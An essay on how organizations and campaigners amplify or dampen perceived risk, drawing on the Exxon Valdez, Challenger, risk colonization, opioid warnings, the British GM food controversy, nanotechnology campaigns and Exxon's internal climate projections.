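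Organizations that have already reassured the public have a further reason to be slow to share bad news, because a new warning invites questions about their old advice. Some agencies also understate a risk because they have too few staff to find it, and outsiders can mistake the low number of problems found for safety. After oil prices crashed in 1986, for example, budget cuts forced a four-day week on Alaska's environmental agency, which was supposed to oversee the company that ran the state's main oil terminal.

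### How organizations can raise a hazard while lowering concern

Kasperson and colleagues mostly described what happens as people pass on the news of an accident. Freudenburg asked how the organizations that run or regulate a technology change the chance of an accident. He called this the organizational amplification of risks. The phrase refers to the hazard itself, not the public's response, and the two can move in opposite directions. Freudenburg (1991), in *Organizational Management of Long-Term Risks*, pointed out that people tend to manage a system less carefully if they think it poses little risk. An organization that issues a reassuring estimate can therefore lower public concern while raising the danger.

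His main mechanism is the atrophy of vigilance, the gradual loss of attention to safety during a long period without accidents. More than 8,000 tankers had used the Alaskan port of Valdez without a catastrophe when the Exxon Valdez ran aground in March 1989 and spilled about 11 million gallons of oil. The reef it hit was on the charts and had a flashing red light. The captain had gone to his quarters and left a third mate in control. The Coast Guard had cut its local radar staff from 60 to 36, and those on duty weren't watching their screens. Alyeska, the oil companies' consortium that ran the terminal, had disbanded its emergency response team in 1982.

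Organizations may understate risk partly out of boredom, but money is a bigger reason. Almost no organization exists mainly to make its own operations safe. When safety work succeeds, no accident happens, so managers who need to save money can easily conclude that the work is unnecessary. Freudenburg suggests that organizations tend to keep cutting it until an accident shows they have cut too much. His account of the cuts at Valdez relies on press reports written within weeks of the oil spill, and he offers it as an illustration, not as proof of a general rule.

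Large organizations also block bad news. Suppose the correlation between what an employee and their supervisor know about a problem is 0.7, where 1 is perfect agreement. If each manager learns of the problem only from the level below, the correlation is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 across two levels and about 0.08 across seven. Real organizations have shortcuts, such as an engineer who telephones the director, so these figures are only an illustration. But employees probably pass on bad news less reliably than other news, especially when fixing the problem would delay something the organization badly wants to do.

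Sometimes nobody has the job of passing on the information. In 1979 an Air New Zealand sightseeing flight hit Mount Erebus in Antarctica, killing 257 people. The airline's navigation staff had changed the destination coordinates in the aircraft's computer, and nobody had the job of telling the pilot.

Freudenburg adds that very low estimates of risk are fragile, because analysts can't foresee every way a system might fail. In a hypothetical case, analysts calculate that a plant has a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster each year, but there is a 1% chance that they have missed a flaw that makes the true figure one in a thousand. The overall chance is then about 11 in a million, and nearly all of it comes from the possible flaw.

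Freudenburg concludes that official risk estimates are systematically too low, but he lists mechanisms that could lower them and doesn't count how often they prove wrong in that direction. He also grants that most risk assessors try to err on the side of caution, and that conscious attention to safety probably reduces risk overall. His argument is a good reason to doubt a very small official figure, but it doesn't show how much larger the true figure is.

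### The Challenger launch and the normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, and its crew of seven died. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of the booster rockets, letting hot gas escape. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, had argued against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and NASA went ahead.

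Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, found that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle on a given flight at roughly 1 in 100, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, he pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. Yet 121 of nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights had failed, about 1 in 25. Two of the 135 shuttle flights ended in disaster, close to the engineers' estimate.

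O-rings had come back damaged from earlier space shuttle flights. On one ring, gas had eroded a third of the radius. Because a ring in a test had failed only when cut a full radius deep, officials concluded that they had a "safety factor of three". Feynman replied that the rings weren't supposed to erode at all, so the erosion meant the design had already failed, as it would have if a crack ran a third of the way through a beam in a new bridge.

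The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger accident expecting to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to their schedule, as the commission's report implied. *Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how NASA's records, interview transcripts and hearings convinced her that the accident resulted from a mistake, not misconduct. For example, the commission was angry that a manager had repeatedly "waived" a launch restriction, which it took to mean that he had ignored it. At NASA, a waiver was a signed document recording that engineers had done an extra review and approved an exception.

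In her study of the Challenger disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalization of deviance, a process in which people gradually come to accept a departure from what they once considered safe. After a flight, engineers would find damage to the O-rings and treat it as a sign of danger. They then analyzed it and decided that the risk was acceptable. When the next flight succeeded, the decision became a precedent for accepting damage again, and later for accepting more of it. The engineers who opposed the final launch had written the earlier assessments themselves.

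Vaughan gives two reasons why nobody stopped this. First, NASA had to compete for its budget, so both engineers and managers thought it normal to give up some safety to save money and time. Second, less information reached each higher level of the organization. In the reviews before each flight, the lowest level had thick packages of charts and a day of argument, while the top level had two pages and ten minutes. Independent safety inspectors visited rarely and heard of a problem only if NASA's engineers had classed it as serious.

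Vaughan rejects Feynman's comparison of the launches to Russian roulette, because the engineers had analyzed the damage and sincerely believed that the shuttle was safe. But Feynman's criticism doesn't depend on insincerity, since he thought that officials had fooled themselves with a mathematical model that nobody had grounds to trust. Both can be right, which is a concern for outsiders, because staff who believe their own reassurances will show no sign of hiding anything. After the shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, a woman at a NASA lunch told Vaughan in tears, "I can't believe we did this again," according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

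Normalization of deviance is easy to find after a disaster, when investigators know which decisions to look for. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that AI companies are drifting in a similar way, as each release that causes no catastrophe makes the next easier to approve. They concede that their evidence also fits companies that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest comparing successive versions of the companies' safety policies, which should change in response to new safety information if a company is learning and in response to competition if it is drifting.

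### Risk colonization

The staff at NASA were trying to judge the danger to the astronauts, whereas *A theory of risk colonisation* (Rothstein, Huber and Gaskell, 2006) is about agencies that come to manage dangers to themselves instead. It distinguishes societal risks, such as threats to health or the environment, from institutional risks, which are threats to the organization in charge, such as legal liability or a damaged reputation. In risk colonization, concern about institutional risks spreads into the way an agency handles societal ones.

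*Colonised by Risk* (Rothstein, 2006) summarizes the theory of how this happens. No regulator can prevent every harm. When oversight was weak, failures could go unnoticed, as when British officials failed to enforce controls against mad cow disease in slaughterhouses in the early 1990s. Governments later gave more work to independent agencies and audited them more closely. This gave the agencies more to fear, because they had to record their failures and anticipate new ones. Many began to present their decisions as calculations of probability, which gives them a defense when harm occurs, since they said in advance that some would. *Institutional Risk* (Merkelsen, 2018) describes a spiral in which regulators try to protect their institutions from criticism and extend risk management into more and more areas.

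Self-protection can also lead an agency to overstate a risk. Rothstein notes that state agencies have come to treat offenders on probation as a problem of risk management. If the public blames officials when offenders commit new crimes but not when supervision is too strict, the officials have a reason to exaggerate the danger. The theory therefore predicts that agencies will pay most attention to whatever they expect to be blamed for, which may not be what hurts people most. Rothstein supports the theory with examples rather than measurements, and some agencies may have adopted risk calculations simply because they are useful.

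### Warnings about opioids before 2011

The public response to the American opioid crisis was too weak for years. *The Political Economy of the Opioid Epidemic*, by Cuéllar and Humphreys, traces the crisis to a quadrupling of opioid prescriptions that began in the mid-1990s. According to the review by Kasperson and colleagues, Cantor and colleagues used SARF to compare the risk signals with the response. They found that the response stayed muted before 2011 while the signals grew stronger, which allowed the crisis to become a national health emergency. After 2011, media attention grew and the public increasingly looked for someone to hold accountable.

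SARF helped Cantor and colleagues describe how the early signals failed to produce a response. It was less helpful for the later period, because a strong response isn't an overreaction when the danger is still large.

Economic incentives have only a small place in SARF, but Cuéllar and Humphreys consider the growth in opioid use impossible to understand without them. Such incentives can weaken regulation as well as increase sales. A researcher who uses SARF can record that an agency did little about a warning. To explain why, the researcher also needs to know who would have lost money if the agency had acted.

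### Holding back a weak warning

The opioid case is easy to judge in hindsight, but it is harder to judge an agency that withholds a weak warning to avoid frightening people needlessly. Suppose a preliminary test gives a 2% chance that a contaminant in a city's water is harmful, and the water agency says nothing while it repeats the test. This is attenuation, but it may also be good judgment. Kasperson and colleagues describe officials in large American cities who help residents prepare for climate change and choose messages that heighten or dampen concern, depending on whether their audience is inclined to denial or panic.

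A calculation can separate good judgment from self-protection. Let p be the chance that the water is harmful, L the harm that a warning would prevent if the water is harmful, and C the worry and spending on bottled water that the warning would cause. An agency that cares only about the public should warn if p × L is greater than C. If p is 2%, L must be more than 50 times C to justify a warning. Silence is then reasonable if the contaminant causes mild stomach upsets, but not if it causes birth defects.

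The agency also suffers embarrassment, R, if it warns people and the water is safe, and blame, B, if it says nothing and the water is harmful. If it takes these into account, it will warn only when p × (L + B) is greater than C + (1 − p) × R. When p is 2%, the two cancel out if the blame is 49 times as bad as the embarrassment. If the blame is less than that, the agency will keep quiet about some dangers that the public would want to know about. If it is more, perhaps because of a recent scandal, the agency will warn too often. Secrecy makes silence more likely, because people can't blame the agency for ignoring a test they never hear about.

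An agency that holds back weak evidence that water is unsafe is probably applying a consistent standard if it would also hold back equally weak evidence that the water is safe. If it publishes preliminary good news but waits for certainty about bad news, it has another motive for waiting.

Even if it is reasonable for the agency to withhold any one warning, doing so often enough becomes a problem. If it withholds 50 unrelated warnings, each with a 2% chance of being right, there is a 64% chance that at least one is right. NASA's engineers also judged the O-ring damage one flight at a time. Once it has finished its tests, the agency could reduce this problem by publishing the warnings it withheld, so that outsiders can see how often it was right to wait.

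## Campaigns against genetically modified crops and nanotechnology

Two European disputes suggest that campaigners' interests are not enough on their own to alarm the public. In the late 1990s, campaigners against genetically modified (GM) crops, whose genes scientists have altered in the laboratory, helped to drive GM ingredients out of supermarkets. A few years later, some of the same groups campaigned against nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices measured in billionths of a meter. They used similar arguments and again demanded a moratorium, but most people took little notice.

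### The British storm over GM food

GM food caused little controversy in Britain until 1996. *The 'Great GM Food Debate'* (Durant and Lindsey 2000), a study of media coverage written for Parliament, describes how shoppers accepted cheese made with an enzyme from modified yeast, and how two supermarket chains sold a GM tomato paste. Two events in 1996 changed the mood. In March the health minister announced that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with BSE, or mad cow disease. In the autumn, soya and maize began to arrive from North America with GM and ordinary crops mixed together. Shoppers had been able to choose whether to buy a few labeled GM products, but most would soon be eating GM ingredients without knowing it.

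Opposition grew through 1998. The frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-label products, the Prince of Wales called for a public debate, and the conservation body English Nature asked for a three-year halt to commercial planting. In August, Arpad Pusztai, a scientist at the Rowett Research Institute in Aberdeen, said on television that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats and damaged their immune systems. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the work, and the institute suspended him, according to Farmers Weekly's *Pusztai's GM work 'flawed'* (1999).

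Campaigners saw a cover-up. GRAIN (1999), a group that supports small farmers, wrote that the institute had placed Pusztai under a gagging order and that there were "strong indications" of pressure from the prime minister's office. It also pointed out that the institute had admitted in its own audit to earlier misstatements about his experiments. People who couldn't judge the rat data could still see an employer silencing a scientist, and official reassurances about beef had recently proved wrong.

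On February 12, 1999, the *Guardian* published a letter, organized by an environmental group, from about 20 scientists supporting Pusztai. GM food then led the national news for eight to ten days. Greenpeace dumped four tonnes of GM soya outside the prime minister's house, and the Conservative opposition, which had already broken with years of agreement between the parties, kept demanding a moratorium. The *Guardian* reported that the science minister, Lord Sainsbury, controlled the patent on an important gene, and wrongly added that Pusztai had used that gene in his potatoes.

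Durant and Lindsey found that the coverage differed more between papers that campaigned on the issue and papers that didn't than between tabloids and serious newspapers. On the same day, the *Mirror* called Tony Blair "The Prime Monster" for eating GM food and the *Daily Telegraph* ran "Blair gives his blessing to GM foods". The campaigning papers raised most of the new issues, and the others reported on them. Science journalists never wrote more than 15% of the news stories. Durant and Lindsey think the letter was only the trigger, and that by then some other event might have had the same effect.

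Food manufacturers and retailers quickly withdrew GM ingredients. The consequences lasted longer across Europe because the European Union (EU) approved no new GM crops from 1998 until 2004, a de facto moratorium. *Not Another GMO* (Jaspers, 2012) reports two explanations from other scholars, that the member states failed to coordinate and that European policy tends to drift toward the rules of its strictest members.

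### What the storm changed in people's minds

Frewer, Miles and Marsh (2002), in *The media and genetically modified foods*, surveyed British attitudes before, during and after the surge in coverage in the spring of 1999. People saw more risk in GM food as coverage increased and less as it declined, as one would expect from SARF. They also came to see less benefit in it, and this didn't reverse when coverage declined. Their trust in the regulators didn't change.

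The fear of GM food was temporary, but people continued to see less benefit in it, which may have mattered more. Shoppers have no reason to buy a food that they think is probably safe but offers them nothing, and supermarkets have no reason to restock it. The first imported GM crops made life easier for farmers but gave shoppers no benefit that they could see.

The surveys show that fear and coverage rose and fell together, but not how much of the fear the newspapers caused. Durant and Lindsey think that editors launched their campaigns because they sensed that readers were already worried, and that the campaigns and the worry then reinforced each other. Trust in regulators stayed steady, which could mean that people had confidence in them throughout, or that BSE had already destroyed the trust that this controversy might have damaged. Frewer and colleagues conclude that SARF is a useful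 start, particularly when the public first encounters a hazard in a crisis.

### Who gained

Several of the groups that raised the alarm benefited from it. The *Daily Mail* and the *Express* were competing for each other's readers, and Durant and Lindsey judge that the campaigning newspapers assessed their commercial interests correctly. They add that such a campaign is risky, because a failed campaign can damage a newspaper's reputation. Their example is the *Sunday Times*, which had once campaigned alone against the accepted science on AIDS.

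Organic producers had the most direct interest, because anyone who wanted to avoid GM food could buy organic. Over the five months of the study, 13% of the articles on GM food also mentioned organic food or farming. The Soil Association, which certifies organic produce and had been fairly obscure, became much more popular. It had opposed GM crops as part of its idea of good farming since long before the controversy, so its gain in popularity doesn't show that its argument was insincere.

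The financial gain to the environmental groups is harder to measure. Genetic Literacy Project, a website that defends biotechnology, claims that opposition to GM food became "a central fund-raising tool" for its opponents. The claim is plausible, but the website is a party to the dispute, and testing the claim fairly would require the groups' accounts from before and after 1999. Their political gain is clearer. Schurman and Munro, in *Fighting for the Future of Food*, credit a small group of activists with changing how the public saw GM food and closing markets to it. In the late 1990s, some of the world's largest firms cut their investment in agriculture or sold their agricultural divisions.

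Biotech firms had an equally strong interest in reassuring the public, and outside Europe they prospered. By 2009 farmers were growing GM crops on 134 million hectares and the industry was worth $10.5 billion, according to figures cited by Diels, Cunha and colleagues in *Association of financial or professional conflict of interest to research outcomes*. Seed companies could also influence what people knew about their products, because their contracts effectively let them forbid unapproved research on a GM seed, even after it was on sale.

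### What the research found, and who did it

The Royal Society's *Review of data on possible toxicity of GM potatoes* (1999) found serious flaws in the rat experiments that had started the argument. The Society, Britain's leading scientific academy, sent the available data to six anonymous reviewers. The GM potatoes contained almost 20% less protein than ordinary ones, so the rats that ate them in the longer experiment also received extra protein, which could have caused the differences between the groups. As far as the reviewers could tell, the people who measured the rats knew which diet each had eaten. The experiments also used too few animals and the wrong statistical tests. The academy added that even a perfect study of one potato with one added gene could not show whether GM foods in general were harmful.

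The medical journal *The Lancet* published part of the work that October. According to edie, an environmental news service, the paper reported that parts of the rats' stomach and gut lining had changed in thickness. The journal's editor, Richard Horton, said publication was "not a vindication of Pusztai's earlier claims", according to a news report reposted by IATP, an American farm policy institute. Times Higher Education reported that two of the experts the journal had asked to review the paper were among its critics.

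Later reviews of the health effects of GM crops have mostly been reassuring. In 2016 the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine found no substantiated evidence that the GM crops on sale were riskier to eat than conventional ones. A 2011 review was less reassuring. According to the Nature Institute, which is skeptical of genetic engineering, it found an "equilibrium" between the number of research groups that judged GM crops safe and the number that raised serious concerns. But counting groups gives a careless experiment the same weight as a careful one, and the Pusztai affair shows how much the quality of an experiment can matter.

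Gilland (2002), in *GM food*, noted that a 2002 Royal Society report found no evidence that GM crops harmed people, yet led to headlines such as "Fears for babies from GM milk". He accused the Society of stressing hypothetical dangers to improve its public standing. If he is right, the Society raised the perceived risk of GM crops even though its own review found no evidence of harm. However, scientists who sincerely wanted to avoid another crisis like BSE might have chosen the same emphasis.

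Diels and colleagues looked for bias in the other direction in 94 studies of the health risks or nutritional value of GM products. Two researchers independently judged whether each study's conclusions favored the product, and a third recorded who had written and funded the study. The table leaves out the two neutral studies, and its last two rows cover only studies that declared their funding.

| Studies | Favorable | Unfavorable |
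|---|---|---|
| At least one author worked for industry | 41 | 0 |
| No author worked for industry | 39 | 12 |
| A company with a stake in the product paid | 5 | 1 |
| Declared funding, no such company paid | 29 | 8 |

All 41 studies with an industry author reached a favorable conclusion, compared with 76% of the others. Diels and colleagues found no link between funding and conclusions, but they had little chance of detecting one because only six studies declared funding from a company with an interest in the outcome. Only seven of the 41 studies with industry authors declared any funding.

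The pattern supports concern about industry research, but it doesn't show that GM food is dangerous. Three-quarters of the studies without industry authors were favorable too. A result could also count as unfavorable without showing harm. For example, a crop designed to be more nutritious than its ordinary equivalent counted as unfavorable if it was only as nutritious. Companies may have slanted or withheld results, or they may have studied only crops they already expected to pass. Diels and colleagues raise both possibilities but can't separate them. They add that governments and campaign groups may also favor research that suits their interests.

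A later and larger study, *Conflicts of interest in GM Bt crop efficacy and durability studies*, found a similar link on a different question, how well crops that make their own insecticide work and for how long. Of the 672 articles it covers, 40% had ties to the industry, and favorable results were 50% more frequent in those articles than in the rest. One explanation it offers is that researchers with such ties choose different topics, which would be a selection effect.

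### Grey goo and the call for a moratorium

Nanotechnology seemed likely to face the same opposition as genetically modified crops. In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler imagined microscopic robots that copy themselves until they have consumed everything on earth, which he called "grey goo". In 2000 Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, warned of "knowledge-enabled mass destruction", and in 2002 Michael Crichton published *Prey*, a bestselling novel about a swarm of such robots. The promises made for nanotechnology were equally extravagant. Jaspers quotes a European Parliament briefing that raised the possibility of using it to dispose of all the waste humanity had ever accumulated.

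The most persistent campaigner was the ETC Group (Action Group on Erosion, Technology and Concentration), a small organization based in Canada. It had already lobbied heavily against Monsanto, the largest seller of GM seeds, according to Scientific American's *Nanotech*. In July 2002 the ETC Group (2002) asked heads of state to declare an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. Its *Size Matters!* (2003) argued that particles with useful new properties might also have harmful ones, and that hardly anyone had checked. *From Nanotechnology's Sidelines, One More Warning* (Feder, 2003) compared the group's publications to software updates, because each kept the earlier material and added to it.

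The ETC Group borrowed openly from the GM dispute. It warned of "Atomically-Modified Matter", and GMWatch, a website that opposes GM crops, carried its announcements. It preferred to talk about "green goo", made from living organisms, rather than grey goo, according to Times Higher Education's *The 'grey-goo' gang takes on humanity's little helpers*. A study Greenpeace published in 2003 raised the possibility that some nanotubes resemble asbestos fibers. Vyvyan Howard, a toxicologist whom the Royal Society had consulted about Pusztai's potatoes, spoke about the dangers of inhaling tiny particles at a meeting of the European Parliament, according to Times Higher Education's *Nanotechnology*.

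Drexler himself had turned against his image of runaway machines that copy themselves. In June 2004 he and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that tiny factories could manufacture things without self-copying machines. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) complained that fear of runaway machines had hampered rational debate and drawn attention away from more serious issues. He still thought such machines were possible in principle. The fear had also become bad for the field he had spent his career promoting, so he had an interest in playing it down. But other engineers could check the argument about factories whatever his motive, and it removed the main reason to expect that anyone would need to build self-copying machines.

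The British government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to examine the risks, and they reported the same summer. According to Jaspers, their report dismissed the self-copying robots and focused on what tiny particles might do once they pass the body's defenses in the skin, gut and lungs. It recommended that factories and laboratories treat manufactured nanoparticles "as if they were hazardous" and that regulators treat them as new substances. This made the campaigners' more modest argument more respectable but undermined their most frightening one.

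### Magic Nano

In late March 2006, Germans who had sprayed their bathrooms with a sealant called Magic Nano began to report trouble breathing. When BfR, Germany's federal institute for risk assessment, issued a warning on March 31, poison centers had received 39 reports, and six people had fluid in their lungs. BfR's *Exercise caution when using "nano-sealing sprays" containing a propellant!* (2006) described the sprays as containing nanoparticles. The manufacturer recalled the sprays.

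The ETC Group responded within a week with *Nanotech Product Recall Underscores Need for Nanotech Moratorium* (2006), which renewed its call for a halt to laboratory research and a recall of consumer products containing engineered nanoparticles. The group's director, Pat Mooney, admitted, "We don't really know if nanotechnology is to blame", but argued that the important point was that no government regulated nanoparticles of a substance it had already approved in larger form. The nanotechnology industry suggested that the recalled product might contain no nanoparticles.

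After meeting the manufacturers and commissioning tests from two laboratories, BfR announced on May 26 that the sprays contained no nanoparticles, as the industry had said. BfR's *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems* (2006) explained that "nano" in the name referred to the thin film that the liquid left on glass and tiles. People had used the same liquid in a pump spray for years without reported harm. By then BfR knew of more than 110 cases, but it had not yet worked out why the aerosol version made people ill. Three weeks later, Awasthi (2006), in *Nanoparticle safety under scanner*, still reported that the product contained silicate nanoparticles.

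The ETC Group's release acknowledged the uncertainty, but its headline called the spray a nanotech product. The group could fairly say that a government has a regulatory problem if it can't tell whether a product contains nanoparticles. It was less fair to use injuries of unknown cause as the reason for urgency. The manufacturer added to the confusion by putting the fashionable word "nano" on the can to help sell it.

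Magic Nano led to nothing like the controversy of 1999 over Pusztai's potatoes, although it seemed at least as likely to set one off. More than a hundred people had fallen ill, whereas Pusztai had reported on rats. An official body had issued the warning, and a campaign group already had a demand prepared.

### Calm, and influence without alarm

In 2012, Jaspers described the previous decade of nanotechnology in Europe as remarkably quiet. Fewer than half of Europeans knew what nanotechnology was, and the media seldom reported on its risks. Friends of the Earth did call in 2008 for a moratorium on nanomaterials in food, and the Soil Association banned manufactured nanoparticles from the organic products it certifies. In France, protesters broke up public debates and called the technology "totalitarian". But there was no boycott, and no national newspaper campaigned against nanotechnology.

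An experiment by the Yale law professor Dan Kahan and colleagues, published in 2009, suggests that this calm could have been fragile. Most people in their American sample knew little or nothing about nanotechnology. Those who were given no information about it held similar views, whatever their values. Among those who read a short, balanced account of its possible benefits and risks, people who valued individual enterprise became more favorable, and people who distrusted commerce became more worried. Learning more therefore didn't reassure everyone, as some supporters of the technology had hoped it would. However, an experiment with a few paragraphs can't show what years of campaigning would do, and this one measured opinions, not behavior.

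Campaigners had some influence even without mass alarm. In 2009 the EU required makers of cosmetics to label certain nanomaterials. Jaspers reports a rumor that the industry accepted the labels to avoid having to seek approval before selling its products. In 2015 the American chain Dunkin' Donuts stopped using nanoparticles of titanium dioxide, a white pigment, in the powdered sugar on its doughnuts, although US regulators allowed them. As You Sow, a group that campaigns through shareholder votes, had put the issue to the company's investors. *The Rise of NGO Activism* (Daubanes and Rochet 2016) cites the case as an example of firms adopting stricter standards than the law requires.

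In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority concluded that it could no longer consider titanium dioxide safe as a food additive because it could not rule out damage to DNA, and in 2022 the EU banned it from food. British and Canadian regulators reviewed the evidence but continued to allow it. Only some of the pigment's particles are in the nano range, so the ban wasn't a judgment on nanotechnology as a whole. The case shows that a company can give way, and a regulator can act, when most of the public has never heard of the problem. The food industry may have needed less persuading because it remembered the 1999 backlash against genetically modified food.

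### Why the results differed

The most obvious explanation seems to be that this was a food scare in a country already worried about food. In January 1999, before the storm, a quarter of British articles on GM food mentioned BSE or something related to it, and Durant and Lindsey treat the BSE crisis as an important cause. This can't be the full explanation, since BSE was in the news well before the GM storm, and the Soil Association and Friends of the Earth both campaigned against nanoparticles in food. By the time of the nanoparticle campaigns, though, the BSE scandal was ten years old and the EU had created a new food safety agency.

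The shops probably mattered as much. Shoppers could not tell whether an unlabeled packet contained GM soya, so even those who were only slightly worried had to complain to the supermarket if they wanted to avoid it. A supermarket could replace an ingredient more easily than a government could change a policy. *Fighting "Frankenfoods"* (Schurman, 2004) argues that the structure of the industry was a primary reason for the campaign's success in Western Europe. Sentience Institute, which studies social movements, similarly concludes that campaigners affect a technology more easily when buyers in the supply chain have more power than sellers. Many nanomaterials went into products that supermarkets had no reason to defend or withdraw, such as electronics and industrial coatings. Dunkin' Donuts, by contrast, gave way over a substance in food sold under its own name.

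Opponents of GM crops could also campaign against Monsanto, a large American company that seemed to be forcing its product on Europeans. *Sustainable Development as Ecological Modernisation* describes agricultural biotechnology as a vulnerable target because protesters could attack it as a symbol of free-market globalization. Jaspers doubts that this distinguishes GM crops from nanotechnology, because nanotechnology's developers include weapons makers, chemical companies and drug firms. But several unpopular industries are harder to campaign against than one company, since nobody could boycott nanotechnology by refusing to buy from a single firm.

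Jaspers gives most weight to politics, arguing that the European Commission had learned from the GM dispute, while admitting that this is hard to prove. This time the Commission funded safety research, reviewed the law early and paid for projects that brought campaign groups into the discussion. It also had a financial interest in keeping the public calm, since it planned to spend €3.5 billion on nanotechnology between 2007 and 2013, more than any other funder. One of its senior health officials publicly criticized some groups for using "panic" to get attention. The Commission's efforts may have given campaigners an alternative to street protest. They are less likely to have reassured the public directly, since most people had never heard of nanotechnology, and protesters in France disrupted the public debates.

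Differences in hazard only partly explain why GM crops caused more alarm than nanotechnology. Uncertainty about nanomaterials was at least as great as uncertainty about GM food, and scientists had specific reasons for concern, including nanotubes shaped like asbestos fibers. If alarm had followed the evidence, nanotubes would probably have caused more of it than GM soya. But "nanotechnology" covers products as different as sunscreen and computer chips, so an average risk for it means little, and this vagueness may have made it harder to fear.

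Comparing countries within the GM dispute helps to separate some of these causes, because the technology stays the same. American companies sold similar crops at home, where opposition was much weaker. *Bio-Luddism in France, Germany, and Spain* (Seifert, 2022) examines activists who destroyed field trials in all three countries, with different political effects in each. The national setting evidently matters, even when the campaigners, their tactics and the crop are much alike.

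### How far incentives explain alarm

An organization that wants attention can't create public alarm at will. The ETC Group, Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and the Soil Association all had something to gain from worry about nanotechnology, but they failed to create much of it. An explanation of the alarm over GM crops based on what campaigners gained from it also has to account for why the same motive had so little effect in the case of nanotechnology.

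The motive wasn't quite constant, however, because an issue entrepreneur gains only if people respond. A group has less reason to spend money on a subject that bores the public. Jaspers notes that environmental groups had few staff or funds for nanotechnology while they were busy with GM crops and a major new law on chemicals. British editors similarly joined the campaign against GM food after their readers had started to worry. Public concern can therefore create incentives as well as result from them, so incentives explain who joins an alarm, and how loudly, better than they explain why it starts.

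The disputes over genetically modified crops and nanotechnology can't show how much campaigners contributed, because they differed in product, decade, companies and public trust all at once, and two cases are too few to separate the effects. Both disputes involved campaigners, so they also can't show whether alarm could grow without them. A better test would include technologies that campaigners attacked without success and that historians have since forgotten.

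European officials handled nanotechnology as they did partly because they feared a repeat of the fight over GM crops. Janez Potočnik, the EU's research commissioner, warned in 2006 that problems Europe ignored early would "come back later with more force". The campaign against GM crops may therefore have helped to keep the one against nanotechnology subdued, by frightening the authorities into acting before the public did.

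## Climate change: companies, scientists and campaigners

Climate change is a better test than nanotechnology of how organizations' interests affect perceived risk. Nobody has measured the harm nanotechnology would do, so nobody can say how worried Europeans should have been about it. By contrast, scientists have forecast global warming since the 1970s, and their forecasts can now be checked against measured temperatures. Organizations with an interest in the issue also took sides early. Oil companies would lose sales if governments restricted fossil fuels, and environmental groups could gain members and influence from public concern. Climate scientists needed research grants, but they also needed their colleagues' respect, which they could lose by raising a false alarm.

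### What Exxon's scientists forecast

In 2015 journalists revealed internal memos showing that scientists at the oil company Exxon had warned its executives about global warming since at least 1977. Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes tested the accuracy of those warnings in *Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (2023). They searched 32 internal documents and 72 scientific papers by company scientists and found 16 temperature projections, made between 1977 and 2003. Company scientists produced 12 with their own models, mostly in collaboration with academics, and took the other four from outside research.

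Supran and colleagues compared each projection with the temperatures observed after its publication, up to 2019 at the latest. Ten of the 16 matched the observed trend within the statistical uncertainty, two were too high and four too low. On average, the company's scientists projected 0.20°C of warming per decade, compared with 0.19°C in 18 academic and government projections from 1970 to 2007.

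A temperature forecast can be wrong because the forecasters misjudge how the climate responds to carbon dioxide or how much carbon dioxide people will emit. To separate the two errors, Supran and colleagues calculated the radiative forcing, the extra energy that greenhouse gases trap, in watts per square meter. If the concentration of carbon dioxide rises from C₀ to C₁, the forcing is about 5.35 × ln(C₁/C₀), so a doubling produces about 3.7 watts per square meter. Dividing a forecast's warming by its forcing and multiplying by 3.7 gives the warming it implies for a doubling.

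Suppose a forecaster expects 1.85 watts per square metre of forcing and 1.0°C of warming, but the actual figures are 1.48 watts and 0.8°C. The forecaster overestimated emissions but was right about how strongly the climate responds to them, because both pairs of figures imply 2°C of warming per doubling of CO2. When Supran and colleagues allowed for such errors, 12 of the 16 projections matched the observations.

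They also gave each projection a skill score, where 100% is a perfect forecast and 0% is no better than assuming that the temperature would stay the same. The company's projections averaged 67% and the independent ones 69%. A forecast of no change is easy to beat when the world is warming, so the similarity between the two groups is more informative than either score.

### What the company said in public

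A 1988 Exxon memo proposed that the company "emphasize the uncertainty in scientific conclusions" about the greenhouse effect. Its executives did so for decades, including after Exxon merged with Mobil in 1999 to form ExxonMobil. The table compares some of their public statements with the company's own research.

| Question | Company research | Company in public |
|---|---|---|
| Can models forecast warming? | A 1982 projection showed 1.3°C more warming at 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide than at 450 | In 2015 the chief executive said the models weren't good enough to show the difference |
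| When will human influence be detectable? | About 2000, give or take five years | In 2004 the company said uncertainty still limited judgments about the human role |
| Is an ice age coming? | A 1977 briefing showed the earth becoming hotter than at any time in 150,000 years | A 2001 press release recalled concern about global cooling in the 1970s |
| How much carbon can people emit and stay below 2°C? | 251 to 716 billion tonnes between 2015 and 2100, consistent with recent estimates | Supran and colleagues know of no public warning |

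The researchers who made this comparison were not neutral. Supran and colleagues disclose that two of them had given expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and had supported campaigns urging investors to sell their shares in such companies. The Rockefeller Family Fund, a charitable foundation, helped pay for the research. When the study appeared, Supran called it the "nail-in-the-coffin" of ExxonMobil's defense, according to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *New study in 'Science' puts a number on what Exxon knew* (2023). ExxonMobil replied that people who say "Exxon knew" draw the wrong conclusions. It also cited a 2019 ruling in which a New York judge cleared it of misleading investors, although that case concerned how the company had accounted for the cost of future climate rules.

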